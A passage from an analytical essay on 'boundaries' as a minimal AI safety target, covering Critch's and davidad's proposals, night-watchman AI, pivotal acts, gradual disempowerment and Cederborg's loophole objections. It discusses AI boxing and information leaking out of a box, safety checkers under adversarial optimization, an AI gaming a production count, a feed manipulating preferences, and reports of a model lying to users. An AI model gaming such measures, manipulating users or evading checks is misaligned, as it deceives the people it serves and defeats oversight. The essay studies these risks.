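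T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

where T moves the real world forward one step and T′ moves the simplified picture forward. In other words, predicting from the simple picture should give about the same answer as waiting to see what happens and then simplifying.

Suppose a factory manager tracks only the number of finished parts and expects 100 parts today to mean 100 sales tomorrow. An AI scored on this count starts making hollow parts. Today's count is still 100, so the left side of the formula gives 100 sales, but 60 parts fail inspection, so the right side gives 40. The manager can no longer choose actions by predicting their results, because details that were once safe to ignore now determine the outcome. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation. Including such cases makes it more plausible that every catastrophe involves a violation, but it also extends the term to most deception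 and much shoddy work, which a checker would find much harder to recognize than a broken lock.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch treats humanity itself as a living system that makes decisions to keep itself going, and he wants AI to respect that. He adds that a living system also needs a sufficiently hospitable environment, which is why davidad adds a few positive goals to the prohibitions. When discussing his 2022 plan, davidad mentioned a minimum of good things, such as everyone having access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compared the approach to law, arguing that people have drawn increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad throughout history, and that this seems to have greatly reduced how much of it occurs.

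The comparison is encouraging, though judges interpret laws and legislatures amend them after something goes wrong. The evidence for the premise is a survey of imagined disasters. A single catastrophe without violations would refute the premise. For instance, people might hand over control of their future through a long series of free choices. davidad could add that loss to the list, but if he has to do this often, the list will start to look like the full account of values it was supposed to replace.

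### Boundaries and preferences

Critch thinks boundaries are a better foundation for AI safety than having the AI do whatever people prefer. Throughout Part 3b, he deliberately avoids defending a boundary by arguing that humans prefer it.

One of his reasons rests on his claim that an outsider can discover a boundary, often just by measuring mutual information, whereas a preference is subjective and can only be inferred from behaviour. If a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning, she may want exercise, fear lifts or be avoiding a colleague. You don't have to know which to see that someone who drags her into the lift has overridden her decision.

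Critch applies this to AI boxing, the attempt to confine an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen outputs. Critch would define the box by the flow of information, whereas some people have proposed that a properly aligned AI would stay in its box because we prefer it to. Suppose engineers know everything an AI has sent to its one permitted screen. If its internal state still helps them predict the traffic on a neighbouring network, information is getting out by another route. The engineers can detect this without any theory of what people want.

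A commenter on the post objected that preferences are also part of the world, and that a system's preferences could be visible, as a program's are when anyone can read its source code. The commenter granted that human preferences usually aren't visible, so others have to infer them from what people do and say. If preferences are hidden, they are probably hidden inside a boundary, and the boundary is then easier to detect and verify than the preferences. This answer works well for people, but for software the goal may be easier to detect than the boundary, since a program's goal can fit on one line while the program runs on thousands of machines. Critch discusses two identical agents that are bound to make the same choice. He says that no Markov blanket separates them for that decision, and that one should model them as a single organism.

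davidad had another reason to prefer boundaries. An AI may describe the world in concepts that are alien to us, and it may replace those concepts as it learns. A rule about dignity or family life could lose its meaning along the way. He hoped that boundaries are a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would all arrive at when they study the world, so that an AI could still recognize a person after it had revised its whole picture of physics.

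Preferences also change, and Critch doubts that anyone knows how they should. Beliefs can be updated by rules such as Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far evidence should raise or lower the probability of a claim. There is no comparable rule for preferences, and using our own preferences to judge which changes would be good is circular. Critch thinks that in practice preferences and moral judgements "slosh around" among people who live near one another.

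An AI that aims to satisfy preferences can sometimes do better by changing them. Imagine a news app that could satisfy 60% of its readers' current wishes, or 90% if it first got them hooked on celebrity gossip, which is cheap to supply. If the app is scored on the share of wishes it satisfies, changing the readers is the better strategy. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this is a general problem, citing extensive evidence that people form their preferences partly through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them. A system that treats those preferences as a fixed target is altering what it is trying to measure.

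Critch doesn't want to stop people from changing one another's preferences, since people who want similar things cooperate more easily. In his view, letting someone change your preferences is a way of opening your boundary, and the question is when to open it. He suggests looking for principles in embryos, whose cells build a body by opening and closing channels to one another. These channels are called gap junctions, and the biologist Michael Levin has studied them in detail, but Critch has not yet derived a rule from them. The news app reaches its readers through their eyes, so by his formula there is no infiltration. Preferences change, which is a good reason not to make them the target, but boundaries don't yet give a better answer in the cases where an AI is most likely to change what people want.

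The premise also covers only where the boundaries are. Choosing which ones to protect takes a value judgement, as with the tumour cell, though davidad's judgement is short and few people would dispute it.

### Useful work with almost no violations

Even a rock violates no boundaries, so respecting them is a useful target only if an AI can do so and still accomplish something important. In August 2023, davidad proposed keeping superintelligent capabilities in a box and extracting only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. Each plan would have to satisfy safety criteria in a way that people can verify, including that it doesn't violate the natural boundaries of humans. He noted that this could work even if AI systems never valued humans as ends in themselves.

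The verification takes place in the world-model, so it is only as good as the model. davidad therefore wanted the model to use ranges of probabilities wherever the science is uncertain. For example, if one reading of the evidence gives a plan a 0.1% chance of killing people and another gives it 20%, the checker would use the 20% and reject the plan. A commenter who summarized this part of his proposal said the hope is that any trick a hostile AI has hidden in a plan will show up in at least one model within the range.

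The range can't be too wide, though. Almost any disaster has a tiny probability under the laws of physics, and a checker that treated every such possibility as certain would never approve anything. The commenter thought much of the difficulty was finding a range that exposes the tricks and still lets good plans through. If this was possible, a small example should be able to show it. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed and said a demonstration was on his list. Two years after Kolly and Segerie explained the plan, a commenter on their post regretted that nobody had produced even a toy version for the video game *Super Mario*, and gave the complete lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending designs of this kind to policymakers.

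davidad also argued that the plan would fail safely. If one of its hypotheses turned out to be false, people would notice before they deployed anything, and the attempt would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. This is convincing if the problem is that no useful plan passes the check, because then nothing happens. It is less convincing if the list of prohibitions has a gap. A dangerous plan that uses the gap passes the check just as a safe plan does, and people who were wrongly confident in the list would have no reason to look again.

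### How long the rest can wait

davidad never claimed that safety was all people would need. He wrote that avoiding catastrophe would buy humanity time, and freedom to experiment with less risk, while it tackled the harder problem of CEV. How to build an AI aligned with "all that is good and beautiful" was to him a possibly useful question, but given how soon he expected powerful AI, probably not one that had to be answered first. In the discussion of his 2022 plan he called the approach a compromise. In the long run humanity would need AI that learns or discovers values, because otherwise it would waste an astronomical amount of what the future could offer.

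According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about finding rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI would have a great deal of influence on the world during that time.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the time matters. Suppose that in any given week there is a 0.1% chance that something disastrous happens which the rule doesn't cover. Over four weeks the total risk is about 0.4%. Over 20 years, or 1,040 weeks, it is

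1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. The weekly risk would probably not stay constant either. As the AI changed the world, the rule would have to deal with technologies and kinds of minds that its authors had never considered. Noise limits have a similar weakness, since a level that does no harm in one evening can damage hearing over a working life.

A few weeks is very little time to find out what humanity wants, given that philosophers have worked on parts of the question for more than two thousand years. The schedule makes sense only if AI systems do most of the research, and people would then have to trust an AI's judgement about values, which the minimal target was meant to avoid. People could instead use the weeks to build something that lasts, such as defences against other dangerous AI systems, but somebody would have to run those defences until the harder problem is solved.

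The strength of the AI matters as much as the time. The commenter who summarized davidad's proposal pointed out that anything capable of finding such a plan also puts the safety rule under adversarial pressure. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous and passes the check by mistake. An AI that considers 100 plans will almost certainly not find one. An AI that considers 10 billion will find about 10,000, and if the dangerous plans also do the job slightly better, it will choose one of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

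A commenter on *Safety First* had understood davidad to want an AI only just powerful enough to stop the spread of dangerous AI. On that reading, the plan also needed to limit the AI's power, because a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would "blow right through" the constraints. Parts of ARIA's later description of the programme seemed to the commenter to promise more than an AI of such limited power. The commenter eventually concluded that "constrained" meant that all the AI's output must pass formal checks, not that its power was limited.

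A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how clever the AI that found it is. But the proof is about the model, and a cleverer AI is better at finding places where the model and the world differ. davidad's intuition was that the known laws of physics leave few differences for an AI to exploit. That may well be right for the motion of planets or machines, but it is harder to believe for the part of the model that describes people, which is where the boundaries lie.

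### What language models already know

The minimal target is attractive partly because giving a machine human values seems hard. A commenter on *Safety First* argued that language models have largely removed this difficulty. People write about their values all the time, and the commenter estimated that about half of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to classify books, is about how to make humans happy. Language models are trained on a great deal of this writing, and even GPT-4, released in 2023, could give fairly good answers to moral questions and point out the possible side effects of a plan. If designers have enough control over an AI to stop it from killing everyone, they can also tell it not to do anything its language model predicts people would dislike, or at least to ask first.

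The commenter agreed that keeping people alive is a much smaller problem than making them happy. A zoo's manual on keeping its orangutans alive is probably a few hundred pages at most. But a language model can absorb terabytes of text, so a short manual helps only if someone wants to put the rules into a mathematical framework that can handle perhaps a hundred kilobytes.

That is what davidad wanted to do. He considered people's informal judgements of plans too inconsistent to rely on, and a language model learns from those same judgements. The commenter also conceded that the model's assessments would become unreliable under strong optimization.

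Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that language models have to learn early in training what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness", which makes such concepts more likely to shape their motivations. But it adds that a system can understand these concepts without caring about them. In the 2026 interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad distinguishes between an AI that has learned a concept, one that acts on it by default, and one that acts on it robustly, even when someone is trying to make it do otherwise.

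Current models seem to have reached the first of these levels and, much of the time, the second. davidad thinks highly of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Vals, a pseudonymous interviewer who sits on the board of the French Centre for AI Safety, replied that many people report it regularly lying to them or leading them into mistakes. A model trained on so much writing about honesty can presumably recognize a lie. davidad also considered OpenAI's o3 further from robust alignment than Opus 4.5, and he attributed the difference to training. Training for o3 relied more on human management and on rewards for answers that a program can check, while training for Opus 4.5 relied more on feedback from other AI systems. Both models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so Opus 4.5 is unlikely to have behaved better simply because it had learned more about human values. This evidence consists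 of users' reports and one expert's impressions, and a controlled experiment could lead to a different conclusion.

Some AI systems are trained without any text. davidad's example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained from scratch to play board games. He describes it as a cold, amoral optimizer.

The objection therefore removes one reason for a minimal target, the belief that machines can't represent human values, but the problem of verifying that an AI will act on those values under pressure remains. Designers could also combine a model of human values with a minimal target. A language model could reject the plans that people would obviously dislike, and a short formal rule could test the rest.

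### Where Safeguarded AI stands now

davidad himself has become much more optimistic about language models. He told Vals that they are probably "in the right basin", by which he means that if they go on reflecting and improving themselves, they will more likely than not end up with good values. He still put the risk at 5–8%, which he called unacceptable.

His programme has changed as well. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that frontier AI had advanced so fast that specialized AI systems to use the programme's tools were no longer the best investment. ARIA would instead spend the money on making the tools broader and more powerful. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes them as a toolkit for mathematical assurance, which means proving that a system does what its specification requires. ARIA plans to show the toolkit's value in cybersecurity. It cancelled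 the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. According to ARIA (2026), davidad led the programme for almost three years before handing it over to Nora Ammann, who wrote the second version of its thesis. He became its technical advisor.

The new work doesn't depend on the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. An engineer can prove that a program never reads another user's files without first settling where a person begins and ends. The tools may still protect boundaries in practice, since software without security holes keeps intruders out of people's computers. davidad told Vals that treating individuals as if they don't overlap is an important approximation for many purposes, but that all the value and meaning come from the overlap.

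## Respecting boundaries and enforcing them

Suppose a gang plans to break into a hospital's computers. An AI that only respects boundaries won't take part, but it may do nothing to stop the attack. An AI tasked with minimizing boundary violations will try to stop the gang, if necessary by breaking into the gang's computers. An AI that helps people defend themselves will repair the hospital's software so that the attack fails, and it doesn't need to act against the gang.

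Writers on boundaries often treat respecting boundaries and enforcing them as one proposal, although the two would give an AI very different powers. Respecting boundaries is a side constraint, which limits what the AI itself may do, whatever its goal. An AI that tries to reduce violations by anyone also has a reason to watch other people, threaten them and sometimes attack them.

### What Critch, davidad and Lakin want

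Critch mostly asks for restraint. He wants an AI to help people as a good electrician does, without taking control of the rest of their lives. He also thinks somebody should be able to stop a dangerous AI by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AI has escaped onto the internet. But he doesn't want AI companies to plan this, and he considers it risky to have an AI carry it out.

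davidad wants restraint at one stage and enforcement at another. At first, the safety check in his 2022 plan would count only the violations that the AI itself adds. For the time after the most acute danger has passed, he wanted an AI that would protect its citizens from one another.

In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin disagrees with davidad's idea of an AI that minimizes boundary violations for its citizens, and promises an alternative. He gives no reason there, but an exchange with a critic suggests one. The critic argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical even though it would have violated Hitler's boundary. Lakin wondered whether the theory would then need a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations". He disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, but he had no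 other answer ready. His later posts put more weight on helping people defend themselves.

### The night-watchman AI

davidad described his enforcer in a series of tweets in August 2022. He called it a night-watchman singleton. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a single power at the top of the world order. The night-watchman state is an idea from political theory, popularized by Robert Nozick, of a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. davidad's AI would guarantee its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans, a baseline of security. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would stop these AIs from going to war. He thought that people could have this freedom only if such a watchman was in place.

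Its objective gives each citizen i two scores. One, bᵢ, is 0 if nobody violates the citizen's boundary and negative otherwise. The other, rᵢ, is 0 if the citizen has a baseline level of access to natural resources and negative if not. The watchman tries to make the lowest score in the whole population as high as possible:

U = min over all citizens i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

davidad gave the objective in words, and one could also read him as adding the two scores for each person. Someone with −1 for a burglary and −1 for a lack of water would then count as −2 instead of −1.

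Judging policies by their minimum score instead of their total can reverse which one comes out better. Suppose ten people live in a building and one of them has a weapon. Under policy A, the AI searches all ten flats without permission, and each search scores −1. Under policy B, it leaves the flats alone, and the owner of the weapon injures one neighbour, which scores −2. Policy B has the better total (−2 against −10), but policy A has the better minimum (−1 against −2).

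| Policy | Scores | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people at −1 | −1 | −10 |
| B | One person at −2, nine at 0 | −2 | −2 |

A has the higher minimum score, so davidad's watchman would search the flats. B has the higher total, so an AI that minimized total violations would not. A side constraint also rules out the searches, regardless of the scores, because the AI may not enter the ten homes without consent. If the injury scored −12 instead of −2, the total would favour the searches too, but the side constraint would still forbid them. If burglars committed the ten violations under A, and the AI violated nothing under either policy, the side constraint would give it no reason to prefer either policy.

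The minimum protects individuals from being sacrificed for small benefits to many others, but it ignores everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose death scores −100 and nothing scores lower. If the watchman knows it will fail to prevent one murder, the minimum is −100 whatever else happens, so the objective gives it no reason to prevent a million more. The usual fix is to compare the worst-off people first and, if they are tied, the next worst-off, and so on. The watchman would then prevent the other murders, but it would still search the ten flats.

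The resource score also gives davidad's watchman a larger role than Nozick's state has. If one citizen owns the only spring and refuses to share it, the watchman may have to take some of the water, and so take a position on taxation and property. Taking the water violates the owner's boundary, which might score −1, but it prevents a shortfall that might score −50.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, observes in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* that most ways of ranking whole worlds leave boundaries out, because they count what happens in everybody's home. He adds that one could rank worlds purely by how well people follow norms about boundaries, but that this is rare in practice. davidad's objective is close to such a ranking, since nobody's happiness, art or religion affects the score. But it still ranks outcomes, so the watchman will violate a boundary whenever doing so raises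 the minimum.

### The price of restraint and of enforcement

A side constraint on one AI does not restrain the others. If a hundred companies run powerful AI systems and ninety-nine respect boundaries, the hundredth can still release an engineered virus. A participant in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* complained of people who build a harmless AI and then hope that nobody else builds a dangerous one. In the same discussion, davidad had suggested that one could forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. A commenter thought such a ban unlikely, because states already use such systems against one another and advertisers have a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries. The commenter wanted methods that help protect people from violations by anyone.

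This also limits what follows from davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis. If the safety scores count only what one AI does, perfect scores mean that this AI won't destroy humanity, but another AI still might. Perfect scores imply safety for the world only if they cover everyone powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or if every AI that powerful is under the same constraint.

An enforcer can deal with the hundredth company, but only by force or the threat of it. In February 2023, davidad wrote that if new and powerful AIs with alien minds may arise, a night watchman that can credibly threaten force is necessary. The threat is credible only if the watchman is stronger than any AI or group of AIs that might resist it. A threat that always worked would never have to injure anyone, and by davidad's test it might not even count as a violation, because it reaches its target through hearing.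 Critch, however, counts a company that threatens to sabotage its competitors as acting by force.

davidad was frank about the main danger. The price of a night watchman, he wrote, is that if it ever suffers "a robustness failure", the game is over. A watchman strong enough to stop every army is also strong enough to stop the people who want to repair it. A side-constrained AI with no special power over other systems can fail too, but others have a better chance of containing the damage.

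Surgery is also a harder case for an AI that enforces boundaries than for one that only respects them. An AI that only respects boundaries can leave the patient and the surgeon alone, whether or not it understands consent. The overzealous protector that davidad imagined in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* goes wrong because it tries to stop other people's violations. An enforcer therefore needs a working account of consent for everyone's dealings with each other, while an AI that only respects boundaries needs one only for its own dealings.

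Critch's objections concern who does the enforcing. His essay argues against the idea that the first company to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to shut down all the others, for example by hacking their systems or destroying their hardware. People who favour this call it a "pivotal act". Critch predicts that a company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and that these people would come to distrust one another too. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before their competitors could react. The competitors would learn of the plan, partly from former employees, and would race harder out of fear for their own safety.

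Critch thinks the argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that AI developers have to do everything themselves. A company could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he prefers many acts by many people and institutions to a single decisive act, even though they are harder to coordinate. A commenter on the earlier essay replied that calling something the United Nations' job is no use if you can't persuade the United Nations to do it. The commenter thinks most people who favour pivotal acts have less hope than Critch that institutions will respond to evidence. Their disagreement is mainly about politics, so the mathematics of boundaries won't settle it.

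### Violating an aggressor's boundary

An enforcer will sometimes have to violate one boundary to protect another, and ordinary morality often permits this. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who breaks into your home with tiny robots to kill you. You may kill the attacker if that is necessary and proportionate, although in other circumstances you may not kill even to save your own life. He also accepts that some abuses inside a country justify crossing its border, and says that infringing a boundary is often justified because it prevents another violation inside it, such as child abuse or genocide.

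davidad thought that perhaps all a night watchman should do is defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". On this view, the watchman would take no revenge and would stop an attack in the way that harms the attacker least. The objective supports this as long as a mild method is available. If the victim's death scores −100 and locking the attacker in a room scores −5, the watchman locks the door.

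If the only way to save the victim is to kill the attacker, however, the minimum is −100 in either case, and the watchman has no reason to choose the victim's life over the attacker's. The sum also gives a tie, though it favours the defenders once the attacker threatens two people. Most people would say that the attacker should bear the harm because he started it, but neither calculation depends on who started it. One could give an attacker's boundary less weight during the attack, as far as the defence requires. That would require defining when an attack begins, which is difficult if, for example, a country has moved its troops up to the border but hasn't crossed it.

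An AI under a strict side constraint may not harm even an attacker. A participant in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* found this unacceptable and thought that a military or police AI should be able to kill if its operators have the authority to order it. With that exception, how well the constraint protects people depends on how the authorities use that power.

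### Helping people defend themselves

*Protecting agent boundaries* lists three conditions for a sword to go into a cat: the sword must exist, it must meet the cat, and the cat must be unable to resist or dodge. One can therefore prevent the violation by restricting swords, keeping swords and cats apart, or making the cat better at protecting itself. One way to keep them apart is to threaten retribution, which discourages attacks.

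In *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?*, Lakin compares protection by an outside party to keeping a child indoors all day, and self-defence to letting the child grow stronger. He admits that most of his earlier work dealt with outside protection, for example by a "global police AI" that davidad's plan might produce, but he thinks self-defence would leave people more autonomous. His suggestions include faster vaccines, stronger encryption, help with contracts and negotiations, and AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. He also mentions cyborgism, the enhancement of human abilities by close integration with machines.

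A commenter worried that people would use the defensive tools to attack, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared the worry but thought encryption was an exception, because encrypting your own files doesn't help you break into anybody else's. He couldn't name an equally clear physical example. When he considered vaccines, he immediately thought of bioweapons. He still believed that physical defence has the advantage when a large enough part of society coordinates. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that one can certify armour only up to a certain force of impact and that an attacker with more force will strip it away. The commenter could see only one lasting arrangement, in which each side can destroy the other.

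Self-defence avoids a single dominant power, but it protects people unequally. A small child or someone who can't afford the tools still depends on others. Lakin's list even includes AI assistants for the police, who protect other people.

### Neyman's proposal

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, independently arrived at nearly the same idea as davidad. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), he asks what people should do with a superintelligent AI if they have learned to align it. He imagines several countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build one while conflict between them escalates and war becomes possible, though not that likely. He argues that a leading country or coalition should build an AI to keep the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty.

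Neyman's watchman would protect states and humanity as a whole by preventing invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would leave one-off murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion was bound to fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to watch the world closely enough to detect such threats, and to stop or audit any project that might create a rival superintelligence. To avoid holding back other AIs forever, it would keep improving itself and raise the limit on what it considered safe.

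Neyman adds duties that have less to do with violence. The watchman should stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and block extortion in negotiations. Before anyone built it, the major powers would agree on a written list of its duties and check that nobody had put in a back door. Later they could amend the list or retire the watchman by consensus. Neyman expects them to accept a compromise because all of them would gain from peace, as the American states did when they agreed on a constitution. He concedes that the compromise might have to include an exception that allows China to invade Taiwan.

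A commenter doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, or let an AI decide which negotiating tactics are underhanded. The commenter also thought the rule about space was unnecessary, since later powers would ignore an absurd claim, much as other countries ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the world. Another commenter raised the problem of the fallback in negotiations, meaning what a country can expect if talks fail, which is where Critch's work on boundaries began. The fallback now depends partly on the possibility of war, so if the watchman bans war, it also changes the fallback. On Earth, existing property rights could perhaps serve as the new fallback, but nobody has such rights in space. The founders might therefore have to settle questions that Neyman hoped to postpone.

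The treaty would also have to define aggression. One commenter asked whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence, and what the watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a persecuted region tries to secede. Neyman proposes having a court-like panel decide unclear cases, or instructing the AI to work out what such a panel would decide. But a court can't create agreement on a question like Taiwan, and the losing side would be unable to resist the ruling.

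Several commenters feared the watchman itself. One wrote that a global body with a monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, especially since it would have to monitor AI development and limit access to space. Another suggested that surveillance could be less intrusive if AIs did the inspecting. A human inspector who searches your house for bioweapons will remember everything else in it, but the operators of an AI inspector can erase everything except its report on weapons. Somebody replied that people would have no reason to trust a promise to erase the rest, and that a government would be tempted to use the same searches for other purposes.

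Neyman's post suggests variants that would divide the power. An American and a Chinese watchman could oversee each other, or one system could decide what to do, another check that the decision is within the rules, and another act on it. How much this helps depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose three watchmen each have a 10% chance of failing. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, compared with 10% for a single watchman. If at least two have to fail, the risk is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. These figures assume that the watchmen fail independently, which is probably not true of three copies of the same model.

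Another commenter objected that if people could align a superintelligence this well, they might do better to have it promote human flourishing. Neyman wants to leave such choices to a later, wiser humanity with much better advice. That is a good reason to prefer a watchman to an AI that immediately reorganizes the world, but it holds only if the people in charge of the watchman eventually give it up.

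### Which target is minimal

The side constraint is the least demanding option. A company can impose it on its own AI without anyone else's agreement, and the AI needs neither power over other people nor a scale for comparing violations, such as burglaries and injuries. A night-watchman AI does need such a scale, along with a list of citizens, a baseline of resources and a rule for dealing with attackers. People have disagreed about these questions of justice for centuries. A night-watchman AI may do much less than an AI that pursues everything humans value, but its designers must still settle some of the disputes that focusing on boundaries was supposed to avoid.

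The side constraint also has the best chance of wide acceptance, at least as a rule for other people's AIs. Almost anyone would want their neighbour's AI not to rob them. Governments may be less willing to bind their own systems, because a strict constraint would rule out espionage and most weapons. A government might agree if its rivals did the same, but it would want a way to catch them cheating. Wide acceptance may therefore depend on some enforcement. Inspectors from many institutions, of the kind Critch's approach would allow, could provide it without a single AI in charge of the world. Purely defensive help, such as repairing the hospital's software, needs even less agreement. The main objections would come from criminals and intelligence agencies, because both rely on security holes.

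## Harms without a violation, and violations without harm

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* predicted that under any precise definition of a boundary, people could easily think of ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing it, or boundaries would be so wide that neighbours crossed one another's all the time, or both. Somebody replied that this was a guess about every possible definition, made without an argument. The objection is fair, but one can still test the guess on the definitions that Critch and davidad have offered.

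### An economy that stops

A critic of Lakin's compilation imagined an AI that automates the whole economy. It waits until people can no longer run farms, power stations and hospitals without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die because they can't support themselves, though the AI never touched anyone.

Lakin's view that breaking a promise is a kind of theft applies only if there was a promise. The AI's owner could instead sell food and electricity under monthly contracts that either side may end, and stop selling when the contracts expire. davidad's test probably doesn't forbid this either, since he thinks even destroying someone's food sources almost surely violates no boundary.

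This AI is hostile, or at least indifferent to whether people live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Nora Ammann, davidad's successor at Safeguarded AI, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why markets and governments serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more to keep them serving people than we notice, because we have never seen the world without it. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

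If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and states no longer depend on people to do it. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure its citizens are represented. Companies can also use their growing wealth to change the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them.

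The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, but they lose their influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a hectare of farmland earns €500 a year from wheat and €5,000 from computers. Farmers gladly sell their land to data-centre companies, and bread gets more expensive. People who have lost their jobs can't afford it, even though nobody has broken into a home, stolen anything or lied.

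*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control does not come from a single agent causing a single defining event. A safety checker that examines one AI's plans may therefore find nothing to reject.

It is uncertain how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might keep a good standard of living through redistribution or by owning capital. Still, the boundary rule permits every step toward the bad outcome. davidad could reply that he wanted the rule to hold for a few weeks, and that this decline would take years. That is a good answer if people do replace the rule within weeks.

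### How long the list of positive goals can grow

davidad's remedy for such gaps is to add "a handful of constructive goals" to the prohibitions. He mentions clean water, sustenance and an atmosphere that people can live in.

An AI that is switched off violates no boundaries, but it also can't achieve positive goals, such as supplying people with water. Positive goals can also conflict with prohibitions. If the data-centre company won't sell the farmland back, the AI must either let people go hungry or take somebody else's land, and its designers have to tell it whether the goal or the prohibition matters more.

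If the economy stopped, davidad's three goals would be a good start, but people would also die from a lack of insulin, heating or sewage treatment. Designers could add these without much controversy, because nearly everyone wants them, whatever else they want from life, and an engineer can measure the supply without deciding what makes a life good. A list of a hundred such items would be tedious to write but would still avoid most disputes about values.

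Relative disempowerment is harder to put on the list. Everyone in that world may have food, water and clean air, and the quality of life may never fall below today's. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity can no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. To rule this out, the list would need an item such as "people keep a meaningful influence over the economy and the state". We would then have to decide whether a voter who follows an AI's advice in every election has influence, and whether everyone should have as much as they have now, when some people own billions and others nothing. Any answer is a theory of how to distribute power, so the list would no longer be minimal, even with only four items.

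The argument for a minimal target depends on people being able to solve the remaining problems later, and they may not be able to if they have lost their influence over the economy and the state. This is a reason to include influence on the list now rather than deal with it later.

### Hurting Steve without touching him

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give to AI, raised a different objection under the same post by Lakin. In his example, Bob hates Steve and has a powerful AI that respects everyone's boundaries. The AI looks through Bob's memories of Steve and works out what kinds of minds Steve would care about. It then creates such minds and hurts them, and makes sure that Steve never finds out.

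Under Critch's formulas, Steve's boundary isn't violated. Infiltration is 0 bits because what happens to the new minds doesn't help anyone predict what Steve will think or do next. Exfiltration is also 0 because the AI learned about Steve from memories Bob already had. The AI doesn't blackmail Steve either, since it never contacts him.

Some people would deny that this hurts Steve, because he never feels anything. But the created minds still suffer. Giving them boundaries too would forbid the AI from making a healthy mind and then injuring it, but the AI could still build a mind that suffers from its first moment because of how it is made, and then leave it alone. This crosses no boundary, because the mind has none before it exists and the AI doesn't interfere with it afterwards. To close this gap, designers would have to forbid the creation of such minds, which would require a view of what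 suffering is and which minds are capable of it.

Cederborg agrees that one can patch his example, but he worries more about the loopholes nobody has thought of. An AI much cleverer than people that wants to hurt Steve will look for ways people could not have found, so closing all the loopholes they can find won't protect him. Cederborg compares this to keeping an AI in a box by sealing every exit humans can find. Making the AI care about boundaries doesn't help either, because it can want to hurt Steve and also sincerely want not to violate his boundary. The two wishes conflict only if every way of hurting him violates his boundary.

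In Cederborg's main example, the AI that wants to hurt Steve is what its designers intended to build, an AI that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Such an AI could want to hurt him because some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. In one of Cederborg's thought experiments, a tiny group of these fanatics comes to dominate an AI that follows a published version of CEV. Lakin and davidad want boundaries to keep people safe until humanity is ready for something like CEV. If Cederborg is right, boundaries would not protect Steve from the AI built at that point.

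If the objection holds, a boundary can't make up for bad motives in an AI that is cleverer than its designers, so somebody has to make sure that the AI doesn't want to hurt Steve. Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them. Steve's boundary would then include the decision about what the AI should want for him. This is less than a veto over everything he cares about, which not everyone could have, since two people may want opposite things done with the same historical monument. But it is still a requirement for how an AI gets its goals, which a list of forbidden acts doesn't include.

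The objection is weaker when the AI isn't looking for ways to hurt anyone. An AI that designs a bridge and has no interest in Steve would find a loophole only by accident. Cederborg says that boundaries may be useful against less powerful AIs and in other situations where no clever AI already wants to do harm.

### Persuasion

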